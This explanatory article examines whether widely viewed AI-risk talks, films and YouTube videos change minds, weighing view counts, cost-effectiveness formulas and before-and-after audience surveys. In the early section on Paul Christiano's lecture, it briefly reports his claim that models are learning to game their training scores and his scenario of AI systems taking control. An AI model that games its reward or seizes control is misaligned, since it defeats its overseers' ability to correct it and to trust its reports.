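# Do widely viewed talks about AI danger change minds? How persuasion about technology risk works

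## What it means to say that a talk changed minds

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and filmmakers have warned the public about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in lectures, online videos and documentaries. The dangers they describe range from fraud and lost jobs to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human control. Some of these warnings have reached millions of people, and those who make them often say the warnings changed minds.

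To say that a talk changed minds is to make a claim about persuasion. Psychologists and political scientists have studied persuasion for decades, mostly on other subjects such as elections, climate change and nuclear war, and few of them have studied AI warnings directly. But their work provides terms for describing what changed, in whom, and why. These terms are needed because "changed minds" can mean half a dozen things that don't always happen together.

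### Three warnings

"The AI Dilemma" is a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that had earlier campaigned against social media's harms. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Harris said friends inside AI companies called him in January 2023 to ask for help raising awareness. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field, turned the interviews into slides, and presented them in New York, Washington and San Francisco. In the notes to the podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, the staff described the audiences as heads of institutions and major media organisations, and said the aim was to close the gap between what the public hears from company presentations and what insiders say. A video of the San Francisco talk, given on 9 March 2023, appeared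 on YouTube on 5 April as the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

Harris and Raskin argued that a handful of companies were racing to put language models into products although nobody could predict or explain the models' abilities. According to the transcript from The Singju Post, they said they had not come to talk about the "AGI apocalypse", the scenario in which an AI smarter than people escapes control. Yet they opened with a survey figure about that scenario, saying that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. Harris asked whether the audience would board a plane if half its engineers gave it those odds. He and Raskin wanted companies to release models to the public more slowly while research continued, and they wanted "a shared frame of reference" for the problem.

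*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas in March 2026 and was on Netflix by September. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks AI experts whether this is a good time to have a child. He hears first from people who fear catastrophe, then from optimists, and then turns to the race between companies, which Harris considers the central problem. The film was meant for a broad audience, but the people involved hoped for different results. Roher spoke of a sort of "first date" with AI, as Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI* reported. The producer Daniel Kwan, in Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, wanted conversation and "a sense of agency". The campaigners who appear in the film went further, calling for "massive public pressure that shifts culture, law, and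 incentives" in the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). The film could easily achieve what Kwan wanted without producing that pressure.

Paul Christiano gave the third warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, to a theatre audience and viewers online. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hosts the annual series, which aims to bring leading safety researchers before the public, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026). Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The journalist Paul Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their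 own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Part of his reasoning, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, was that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that he wanted developers to "slow down immediately" and to train no bigger models until they have the means to slow down later.

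### What can change in a viewer

Researchers have to infer what people think from their answers to questions, and different questions measure different things. The table gives the six terms that matter here, with examples about an imagined viewer, Dana, a bookkeeper who watches *The AI Doc* because her brother sent her the link.

| Term | Meaning | Dana before | Dana after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of a danger, or naming it unprompted, whether or not one believes or understands it | Has heard that some scientists fear AI could wipe people out | No change |
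| Belief | How likely a person thinks the danger is, usually given as a probability | 2% this century | 10% this century |
| Concern | How worried a person says they are | 3 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Salience | How high an issue ranks among all the issues a person cares about | Ninth, well below rent and health care | Still ninth |
| Understanding | Being able to explain how the danger would arise, and to answer objections or judge new cases | Cannot explain it | Knows that companies are racing, but cannot say what would go wrong |
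| Attitude | A favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, here AI, its makers or its regulation | Likes the chatbot she uses at work; no view of the companies | Still likes the chatbot; distrusts the companies |

A pollster who asked Dana how worried she is would conclude that the film had changed her mind, but one who asked her to name the most important problem facing the country would see no effect.

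Awareness, concern and belief can also vary separately in real people. Wells wrote that he had been "distractedly reading" about the risks of AI for some time, and that the Toronto lectures made them "feel more real and urgent". His concern rose, though he already knew about the risks. The same lecture left another journalist unmoved. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, called it a "bizarre appearance" and argued that Christiano's seat on the board of an AI company undercut the message. Wilkins was well aware of the warning but gave no sign of believing it.

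A probability means little without an event, a deadline and a condition. This complicates measuring belief, which looks like the easiest of the six because it comes as a number. For example, Wells reports that Christiano put a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. Wilkins quotes him giving "maybe 20 percent" to a wider event within one year, in which AI systems with the wrong goals leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) describes an interview a week later in which he put a takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. These numbers need not conflict, because they are answers to different questions. A survey that asks only about "the risk from AI" would lump them together.

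People can agree on how much a film changed someone's mind and still disagree about whether the change was an improvement. The linguist Emily Bender gave an interview for *The AI Doc*, but Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, dismissed the film as "hype" and praised a rival, *Ghost in the Machine*, for leaving its viewers better informed. A critic like Bender would see Dana's jump from 2% to 10% as harm done by the film, while someone who shares Harris's fears would see it as a start. The only change both would call an improvement is better understanding, and Dana's barely changed.

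### The claim in six premises

Spelled out, "this talk changed minds" rests on six premises:

1. People who were not already convinced paid attention to it.
2. Their answers differed afterwards.
3. The talk caused the difference.
4. They understood more.
5. The change lasted.
6. It affected what they want or do.

The first three are enough for a modest version of the claim. The people behind these warnings hoped for clarity, a shared frame of reference and public pressure, so their version requires the rest as well.

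A talk can draw a large audience without changing any minds if the audience already agrees or isn't listening. If everyone at a lecture already works on AI safety, the applause will be long, but the speaker will have persuaded nobody. Online, someone who plays a video to the end while chopping onions adds as much to the view count as someone who watches attentively.

Paying attention to a film doesn't guarantee that viewers will change their answers, either. Someone can leave the cinema gripped, tell five friends to go, and still put the danger at the same 2% as before. An unchanged average also doesn't mean that nobody changed their mind. If fifty viewers out of a hundred raise their estimate by ten points and the other fifty lower theirs by ten, the average stays the same even though every viewer's estimate has changed.

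Enthusiasts most often skip the third premise, on cause. Harris and Raskin spoke in San Francisco days before OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, and their video went online about three weeks after the release. Anyone who grew more worried that spring could have been reacting to GPT-4 rather than the talk. The film *The AI Doc* has the same problem. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) noted that between the film's release and the autumn of 2026, AI-driven hacks and other incidents further alarmed people who study the technology. A person who saw the film in March and felt more afraid in October might have felt just as afraid without it.

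People can also change their answers without understanding any more than before. Wilkins attached Christiano's coin toss to "the next year or so", whereas Wells gives three years and a condition about speed. A reader who trusted the shorter deadline would have become more alarmed and less accurate. Harris and Raskin later made a follow-up episode to correct myths about their subject. Conversely, a viewer may understand the argument properly for the first time, find a flaw in it, and worry less.

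Harris and Raskin themselves doubted that a change of mind would last. Raskin told the San Francisco audience that he had explained image generators to reporters, who nodded along and then asked which database the pictures came from. He said their minds had stretched like a rubber band and snapped back. Harris warned that the same "snapback effect" would set in once listeners left the room and went back to ordinary news about chatbots. Researchers use the term persistence for the share of an initial change that remains at a later measurement. If a talk raises someone's concern by two points that night and half a point remains a month later, persistence is 25%.

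The last premise fails whenever a person's worry lasts but changes neither what they do nor what they think about policy. The Center for Humane Technology's web page for the film *The AI Doc* offers viewers who wonder what to do next a discussion guide, a set of policy principles and an invitation to join a campaign. Dana's worry might stay at 7 out of 10 for years while she uses none of these, votes as she always has, and tells a pollster that she has no opinion on AI law.

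### How researchers test the claim

In a before-and-after study, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after a talk, without a comparison group. This method is cheap and shows whether answers changed, but it cannot separate the talk's effect from the effects of anything else that happened in between, including having already answered the questions once.

Some of the change in people's answers may be a demand effect, in which respondents guess what the researcher or speaker hopes to hear and answer accordingly. This is hard to rule out. Kwan recalls that after a screening for high school pupils in Salt Lake City, a heavy user of ChatGPT said the film had made him question how he was using it. Perhaps it had, but if he was talking to the people who made the film, he had a reason to be kind, and Kwan had a reason to remember him rather than the pupils who were unmoved.

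Self-selection means that people choose whether to attend or watch a talk, so the audience differs from the public. People who buy a ticket to hear about AI danger were probably already worried about it. A researcher who compared them with people who stayed at home would therefore mistake a difference that existed before the talk for an effect of the talk.

A randomised experiment deals with that last problem. Researchers randomly assign people to see a message or not, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and researchers can attribute later differences to the message. Suppose viewers' average concern is 5.0 out of 10 in March and 6.2 in April, after they have seen a talk. A before-and-after study would show a rise of 1.2. But if a comparison group who watched something about volcanoes rose from 5.0 to 5.7 over the same month because of the news, the talk accounts for only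 0.5 of that rise.

Random assignment does not remove demand effects, since people who have just watched a warning can guess the purpose of the next question and may adjust their answers. Researchers try to avoid this by asking later, in a survey that looks unrelated. Earlier exposure to the same message, called pretreatment, also leaves less room for a new exposure to have an effect. By November 2026 someone like Wells had been reading about AI risk for months. If an experiment found that one more lecture barely moved such people, the lecture might be weak, or earlier warnings might already have changed their views. An experimenter can also pay a thousand strangers to watch a video to the end, but outside the laboratory the people it would move most may never watch it.

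## Who watches, and for how long

The first premise is that people who were not already convinced paid attention. Platforms publish many figures on attention, but the best known, the view count, is a poor measure of it, and there is almost no published platform data on what viewers believed before watching.

### What a view count records

YouTube views count playbacks rather than people. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* explains that the company filters out bots and "low-quality playbacks", such as one person streaming a video in several tabs, and that it counts some plays of a video shown as an advertisement. Until August 2026, a playback also had to last for a minimum time. According to PPC Land's *Explaining YouTube views*, the company never disclosed that minimum, and the thirty seconds that people often quote comes from the rules for advertisements. Since 24 August 2026,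 YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, even if the video started only because someone's cursor rested on the thumbnail, and it now calls the old measure an "engaged view" (YouTube, 2026). It did not recalculate existing totals, so a million views from 2025 probably represent more attention than a million from late 2026.

A video's view count can overstate or understate its audience. When the YouTuber Hank Green recommended a video about AI, he told his followers to watch it twice so that YouTube would show it to more people, and anyone who did probably added two views. The count can also be too low, because a family watching together adds only one view.

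Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours people spent watching a title by its running time, according to What's on Netflix's *Wayward, House of Guinness and Alice in Borderland Make Debuts* (2025). If a hundred people watch the first tenth of a film, Netflix records ten views, where YouTube would record a hundred.

Cinema takings come closer to a count of people. *The AI Doc* took $1,271,825 in American cinemas, about half of it on the opening weekend, according to the film database The Numbers. At $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 admissions. When the film reached streaming services, the Center for Humane Technology wrote that hundreds of millions of people "can now see" it, but that is the number of people with access, not the number who watched.

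### Nine minutes per view

Some of the most detailed public figures on videos about AI danger come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and considers AI the most pressing issue facing society. In 2025 it started a YouTube channel, AI in Context. The first long video, which runs for 34 minutes, retells *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form of how companies might build superhuman AI within a few years and lose control of it. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but 80,000 Hours (2025) reported nearly two million in the first week. The second, released that October, is about the episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". At the end of the year the team published its costs and results:

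| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour of engagement | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Dividing the hours by the views gives 9.4 minutes per view for the first video and 9.3 for the second. Nine minutes is enough to hear a good part of an argument, and far more than most advertisers get. But very different audiences can produce the same average. Every viewer of the AI 2027 video might have left after nine and a half minutes, or 28% might have watched to the end while everyone else left immediately. By Netflix's method, the video would have about 2.5 million views instead of 8.9 million.

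The difference matters because the team put much of the video's emotional weight, and its advice on what to do, at the end. Some evidence from TikTok suggests that audiences do split into people who leave early and people who stay. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips of interviews about AI risk there, wrote in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025) that only about 18% of viewers of his most popular clip were still watching at the halfway point, but most of those finished it. That clip lasted a few minutes, so the pattern may not hold for a half-hour documentary.

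The AI 2027 video cost eleven cents per hour of viewing, but how much an hour of viewing is worth is uncertain. The 80,000 Hours team guessed that it was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Video viewers are more passive, and fewer of them are the people the organisation most wants to reach, although more of them would never otherwise have come across it. On those guesses, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The team thought even the worst case compared well with other programmes it considers worthwhile.

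It also acknowledged that it had no good data on who was watching or on whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, the team replied that it had not yet settled on a final measure, called this its biggest open question, and hoped for clarity within a quarter or two. Two later updates gave higher view counts but included no survey of viewers. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reported more than three million views for the second video in March, and a hiring notice by Koehler (2026) reported more than ten million for the first in May. For its next video, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 80,000 Hours tried to make the next steps for viewers clearer. A commenter thought the result might be too technical for a general audience, and asked who it was for and whether the team had tested it on anyone.

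### Putting a value on a minute

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted to compare such channels in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. Both are involved with Manifund, a platform that funds some of these videos. They took the minutes people had watched and multiplied them by three judgements of quality:

*Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm*

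- **Qa, quality of audience**, is 1 for someone picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence or resources.
- **Qf, fidelity of message**, reflects how important the message is and how well it gets across. An average video by Robert Miles, a YouTuber who explains AI safety, scores 1.
- **Qm, alignment of message**, runs from 1, for exactly the message the rater wants to spread, to −1 for its opposite.

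Dividing the result by the money spent gives a measure of cost-effectiveness.

Trazzi's YouTube channel, The Inside View, shows how much the judgements matter. He mentioned that one 12-minute video had 40,000 views and that people watched about 40% of it on average, which is 40,000 × 12 × 0.4 = 192,000 viewer-minutes. Abramovitch rated the channel's overall quality at 0.2, which would make the video worth 38,400 quality-adjusted minutes. Trazzi rated the channel at 6 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 1 for alignment, which multiply to 2.7. That would make the same viewing time worth 518,400 quality-adjusted minutes, or 13.5 times as much.

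They could have differed by far more. Abramovitch gave 0.1 to 100 as the normal range for audience quality and 0.01 to 10 for fidelity, so these two factors alone can change a score a millionfold. The alignment factor can also make a score negative. Emily Bender, who dismissed *The AI Doc* as hype, would presumably score a minute of it below zero, while Tristan Harris might give it nearly full marks.

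The measured numbers were also unreliable. Miles replied that Abramovitch and Chen had overstated his funding and left out the videos he made for another channel, Computerphile. He estimated that they had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Abramovitch welcomed corrections and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own ratings. Chen said he was more confident in the ranking of the channels than in the value of a quality-adjusted minute, but errors and disagreements this large can easily change a ranking.

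Several readers had a more basic complaint, that the formula measures exposure and not effect. One pointed out that YouTube offers no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs, and suggested "cost per view" as a more accurate description of the results. Another compared viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. If anything, that comparison makes the formula look better than it is, because researchers have run trials to measure how much malaria a net prevents, so a count of nets can be turned into an estimate of lives saved. Abramovitch and Chen had no such figure for a minute of video.

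Abramovitch agreed that a funder's real aim is to get people to think, change careers, protest or write to government. He defended minutes watched as an imperfect proxy for engagement, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video lasting a minute or less. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, while Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes fell only slightly. When Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's short clips came first by a factor of six.

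Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. His best example was a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives. It produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and a larger channel drew 1.4 million views but, he believed, many fewer emails. Counting emails is closer to measuring an effect than counting views, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the people who wrote may have been worried for years and needed only a link. Trazzi thought the measure might also miss long-term effects, since a video can be the first step towards a career change that takes years.

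Asking viewers would be more direct. A Berkeley economics student requested $14,800 on Manifund to hold eight watch parties of ten people each, test what participants understood, and use the answers to calibrate the formula. That would help with fidelity, though eighty people who choose to watch AI safety videos in Berkeley would not be representative of the public.

The formula also has no term for what viewers thought beforehand. A minute watched by someone who has feared AI for a decade counts at least as much as one watched by a doubter, and may well count for more. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highest after asking roughly fifty people, mostly at gatherings in the San Francisco area, to name AI safety YouTubers. Nearly all thought of Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. One commenter argued that Trazzi's channel deserved a higher score because many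 of its viewers were probably already interested in AI safety. That makes sense if the aim is to recruit researchers, but it is a reason to discount the audience when judging whether a video changed minds.

### Who chooses to watch

Few people come across a long video about AI danger by chance. Most viewers see a thumbnail on YouTube and decide to click. Only 4% of the traffic to the AI 2027 video came from outside YouTube, through group chats, social media and the like, and for the MechaHitler video it was 1.1%. Dana, who watches a film because her brother sends her the link, is therefore an unusual viewer.

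80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes how the team made dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after release, and tested them against each other for about six hours at a time while YouTube's recommendation system was finding an audience for the video. This process selects for people who are likely to click. They may be new to the subject, but they are unlikely to be bored by it.

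Some evidence suggests that the audience spread beyond existing supporters. 80,000 Hours announced the AI 2027 video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, and the share of people who clicked on the video rose after that first wave, as YouTube offered it to strangers. The reactions are harder to interpret. Of the viewers who pressed "like" or "dislike", 97.3% pressed "like", but likes amounted to only about 4% of views. People who found the subject silly mostly didn't click or left without responding, though some stayed to complain about fear-mongering.

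Political scientists call the tendency to choose media that fit one's interests and opinions selective exposure. Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson studied its effects in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), a book about partisan television news in the United States. In experiments, they assigned some people to watch partisan news and others to watch entertainment, and let a third group switch between the two. The news had less effect on opinions when people could choose. Some of them switched to the entertainment, and regular viewers of partisan news tend to have strong opinions already, so the news has less effect on them.

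The same two discounts apply to a warning about AI. Suppose it raises concern by one point among people paid to watch it in an experiment. If only a fifth of the public would choose to watch it, and they respond as the paid viewers did, the public's average concern rises by 0.2 points. If that fifth is already worried and moves by only 0.3 points, the average rises by 0.06. Live events have the same problem. The audience at one Harvard talk, for example, was already worried when it arrived.

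The second discount may be smaller for AI than for party politics. Most people who watch partisan news chose their side years ago, while someone who clicks on a video about superintelligence may be curious and undecided. But Trazzi's impression from talking to viewers of AI safety channels is that they tend to subscribe to all of them. If so, adding up the views of five videos on the same scenario counts many of the same people five times, and those people have little left to learn from the fifth video.

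Paid promotion can reach people who would never have clicked on a video, but a commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post objected that these people may have very little interest in it. Chen agreed that advertisements reach less engaged viewers by default, but suggested they might still be a good way to introduce new people to the basic ideas. Campaigners who want to persuade doubters have to accept that many will stop watching.

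A very large audience can make up for a lot of this. If one view in a hundred of the AI 2027 video came from a doubtful person who kept watching, that would be 89,000 people, nearly as many as saw *The AI Doc* in American cinemas. The published figures are equally consistent with a tenth of that number or ten times that number.

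## Changes measured straight after a talk or video

Only a few researchers have questioned people about AI danger both before and after a warning. Most of them found that within minutes, people's answers moved closer to the warning's view. This probably makes the second premise, that people's answers differed afterwards, the easiest of the six to support. It is harder to say how big the difference was and how much of it reflected a change of mind.

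### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, followed by a two-sided conversation that included some objections, and then questions from the audience. Greg Kestin of Harvard and Soares himself surveyed the audience and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

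Kestin and Soares asked the same three questions before and after the event. The first was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming its development goes ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The second was how confident they were in that estimate, and the third was whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The researchers collected 129 surveys before the event and 113 after it, and could match the two for 89 people.

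| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median probability (midpoint of the range) | 50% | 70% |
| Share of people answering 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Share "very" or "completely" confident | 17% | 28% |
| Share agreeing that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Share strongly agreeing | 73% | 85% |

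Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. Some of the 54 may have changed their minds a little, since someone who went from 42% to 58% would have ticked the same box twice.

The abstract gives the medians, which rose from 50% to 70%, about three times the mean's rise of 6.4 points. The mean is the better summary because it takes everyone's answer into account. Kestin and Soares treated each range as its midpoint, so the median could take only seven values. If you rank 89 people by their answers, the median is the answer of the 45th. If 44 people had answered 60% or more before the talk, and one more had then moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, the median would have jumped from 50% to 70%, while the mean would have risen by 20 ÷ 89, or about 0.2 points. More people than that changed their answers at Harvard, but the median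 still moved by only one range, the smallest step possible.

That rise is very unlikely to be luck. Kestin and Soares calculated that their data were 3,734 times as likely if answers had shifted as if they had not. But this ratio doesn't show why the answers shifted, and it would be just as high if the 29 people had moved up to be polite.

The audience was also unusual before the talk began. Kestin and Soares adapted their first question from one that Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers in 2023. The median researcher answered 5%, while the Harvard audience started at 50%. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap to factors including who chooses to attend an event with such a title, two years of progress in AI, and an instruction to assume unimpeded development that the researchers weren't given. There was even less room for persuasion on the third question. In a national poll in July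 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that the risk should be a global priority. In the hall, 93% agreed before the talk, and the rise to 96% afterwards represents two or three people.

### Newcomers and experts

The average hides large differences between people who knew the subject and people who didn't.

| Familiarity with AI existential risk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
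| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

(One further person, who had known nothing at all about the subject, also moved up.)

Kestin and Soares concluded that an event like this is most likely to shift the views of newcomers. Pretreatment would lead us to expect this, because people who have heard an argument many times have already reacted to it. The groups began with similar estimates and diverged only afterwards, which counts against the simpler explanation that the experts started too near the top of the scale to move higher.

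Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so the talk could have influenced the answers. Asking beforehand would have prevented this. Someone whose estimate had just jumped by twenty points might well decide that they had known only "a little" before the talk, while someone who was unmoved might conclude that they had already known it all. Even if familiarity made no difference, these reactions would produce some of the pattern in the table.

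The fall among experts comes from two people out of ten changing their answers. Kestin and Soares called it tentative, but suggested that experts may have been better able to engage with points raised in the conversation, such as whether language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. That may be right, but two changed answers are too little evidence to support an explanation.

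Kestin and Soares also saw signs of "belief updating" in people's confidence. Confidence rose most among the newcomers, by 0.8 on the five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. They reasoned that people who were merely confused would have become less sure. But confidence after one event is a poor guide to understanding, because an audience swayed by a good speaker would also give higher answers and feel surer of them, whether or not it had followed the argument.

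The talk changed newcomers' views the most, but they were the least likely to be there, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to persuade the public. Only 16 of the 89 people knew little or nothing about the subject, while 42 knew a great deal or called themselves experts.

### The other half of the audience

About half of those who attended are missing from the result. Forty people answered before the event but have no matching survey from afterwards, and others never answered at all. Their absence skews the result if they reacted differently from the people who were counted. For example, people who found the talk silly may have been less likely to stay and fill in a form than those who found it gripping.

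If the forty people who answered only beforehand had all kept their estimates, the mean rise would be 4.4 points across 129 people, instead of 6.4 across the 89 who answered both times. If everyone else in the hall had also kept theirs, it would be 3.2 points. To cancel the rise, the forty would have had to lower their estimates by an average of 14 points, which is hard to believe when only six of the 89 lowered theirs at all. The missing surveys probably make the effect look bigger than it was, but they can't account for all of it.

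Soares also had an obvious interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Putting the medians in the abstract made the result look better. But he and Kestin also published the means and the fall among experts, and they listed most of the weaknesses themselves: the self-selected audience, the missing surveys, the coarse ranges, the reliance on self-reported knowledge, and the use of a single event with one speaker.

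### Articles and videos shown to strangers

Paying strangers to watch or read something avoids the problem of an audience that chose to come. The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know about existential risks, did this more than three years before the Harvard event. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys, each with fifty American or Dutch adults from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each group saw one news article or video. These included a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a 500-word Vox article.

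Before and after, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years and estimated the percentage chance that AI would do so. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This 6.8-point rise is close to the Harvard figure but began from a much lower start, so the online participants' estimate grew by half, compared with an eighth for the Harvard audience.

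On the list of events, an average of 40% of participants either added AI or moved it higher, with results for single items ranging from 26% to 64%. The Observatory called this a rise in awareness, but some increase was almost certain, because participants had read or watched a warning that AI could end humanity only minutes earlier. More than 90% of participants had left AI off their first list, and surprisingly, at least half of them left it off again after the warning and named three other things. This suggests that many of them were not answering to please the researchers.

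Videos moved the estimates more than articles did, by a reported 4.8 points on average. The videos also had different speakers and made different arguments, so this doesn't show that film persuades better than print. A CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears did especially well. One commenter on the Observatory's summary credited Hawking's reputation as a genius, and another credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also appears in the clip, but the study can't show which explanation is right. A third commenter warned that Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

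In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans, again assigning fifty people to each item. It used seven new items and added a question about concern.

| Item | Added AI to the list or ranked it higher | Rise in mean extinction estimate | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
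| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

All seven items raised both the average estimate and the average level of concern, but not in proportion. The Fox News video raised the estimate as much as The Economist's item did, but raised concern about half as much. The Observatory deserves some credit for candour in reporting that an article by its own director, Barten, came joint last in raising the estimate.

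The Observatory attributed the differences between items to trust. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time had some trust in that outlet, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. With fifty people per item, a gap of 48% to 30% is 24 people against 15, which could be chance. The gap between the two Fox items together and the four highest-scoring items is too large to be chance. But the Fox video was about the White House responding to concerns, while the CNN and CNBC videos gave a professor's case for a pause. People may have changed their views less because they distrusted Fox or because they heard less of an argument. The ranking of outlets might also be quite different in a group made up mostly of Trump voters.

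Longer articles had larger effects on the list of events, and longer videos had slightly larger effects. The Observatory was right to ask for more data before anyone relied on this pattern, because the two rounds included fourteen items and there were exceptions in both formats.

The most useful result from the second round may be the rise in the share of participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any of the items. The share was 6.9% in December 2022 and 12.3% in a new group in April 2023. The Observatory described this as growth of 178%, but the rise was 78%, because 12.3 is 178% of 6.9. The Observatory suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT caused the rise, and at least 80% of the people in every survey had heard of the chatbot.

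If a campaigner had questioned people in December, shown them a talk in January and questioned them again in April, news in between might have caused the same rise even if the talk had done nothing. The Harvard study and the Observatory's surveys largely avoid this problem, because very little news can reach someone between the first question and the second. But because the gap is so short, we can't tell from either whether the change lasted.

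### How easily the answers move

People asked the same unusual question twice often give different answers, even if nothing has persuaded them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found this almost by accident in a poll it called small and scrappy. In the poll, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The mean rose by about 1.3 points.

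One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising people's estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

 AI Impacts found such answers hard to make sense of unless many of the changes were random noise.

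The format of the question also affected the answers. People changed their answers more often when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. When they chose from buttons, including one for "less than 1%", they gave lower estimates from the start.

Against that background, the Harvard result looks like fairly solid evidence that something at the event raised people's answers. Random variation should lower about as many answers as it raises. If it had moved 15% of the Harvard audience in each direction, as it might have done in the AI Impacts poll, about 13 people would have lowered their answers, but only six did.

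Whether people raise or lower their estimates seems to depend on whether they also hear the other side. In its first, smaller round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the counterarguments were removed, more people raised their estimates than lowered them.

A public debate in June 2023 points the same way, though less clearly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The organiser, Munk Debates, reports a three-point swing towards the sceptics on its page for the *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Karl von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, writes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that 67% of the audience accepted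 the threat at the start and 64% at the end. At the start, 92% said they might change their minds. But the voting system broke down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and nobody outside Munk Debates knows how many people replied. If a few more believers than sceptics ignored the email, the share could have fallen by three points without anyone changing their mind. Kestin and Soares avoided that problem by matching each person's two answers.

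### How much could be politeness

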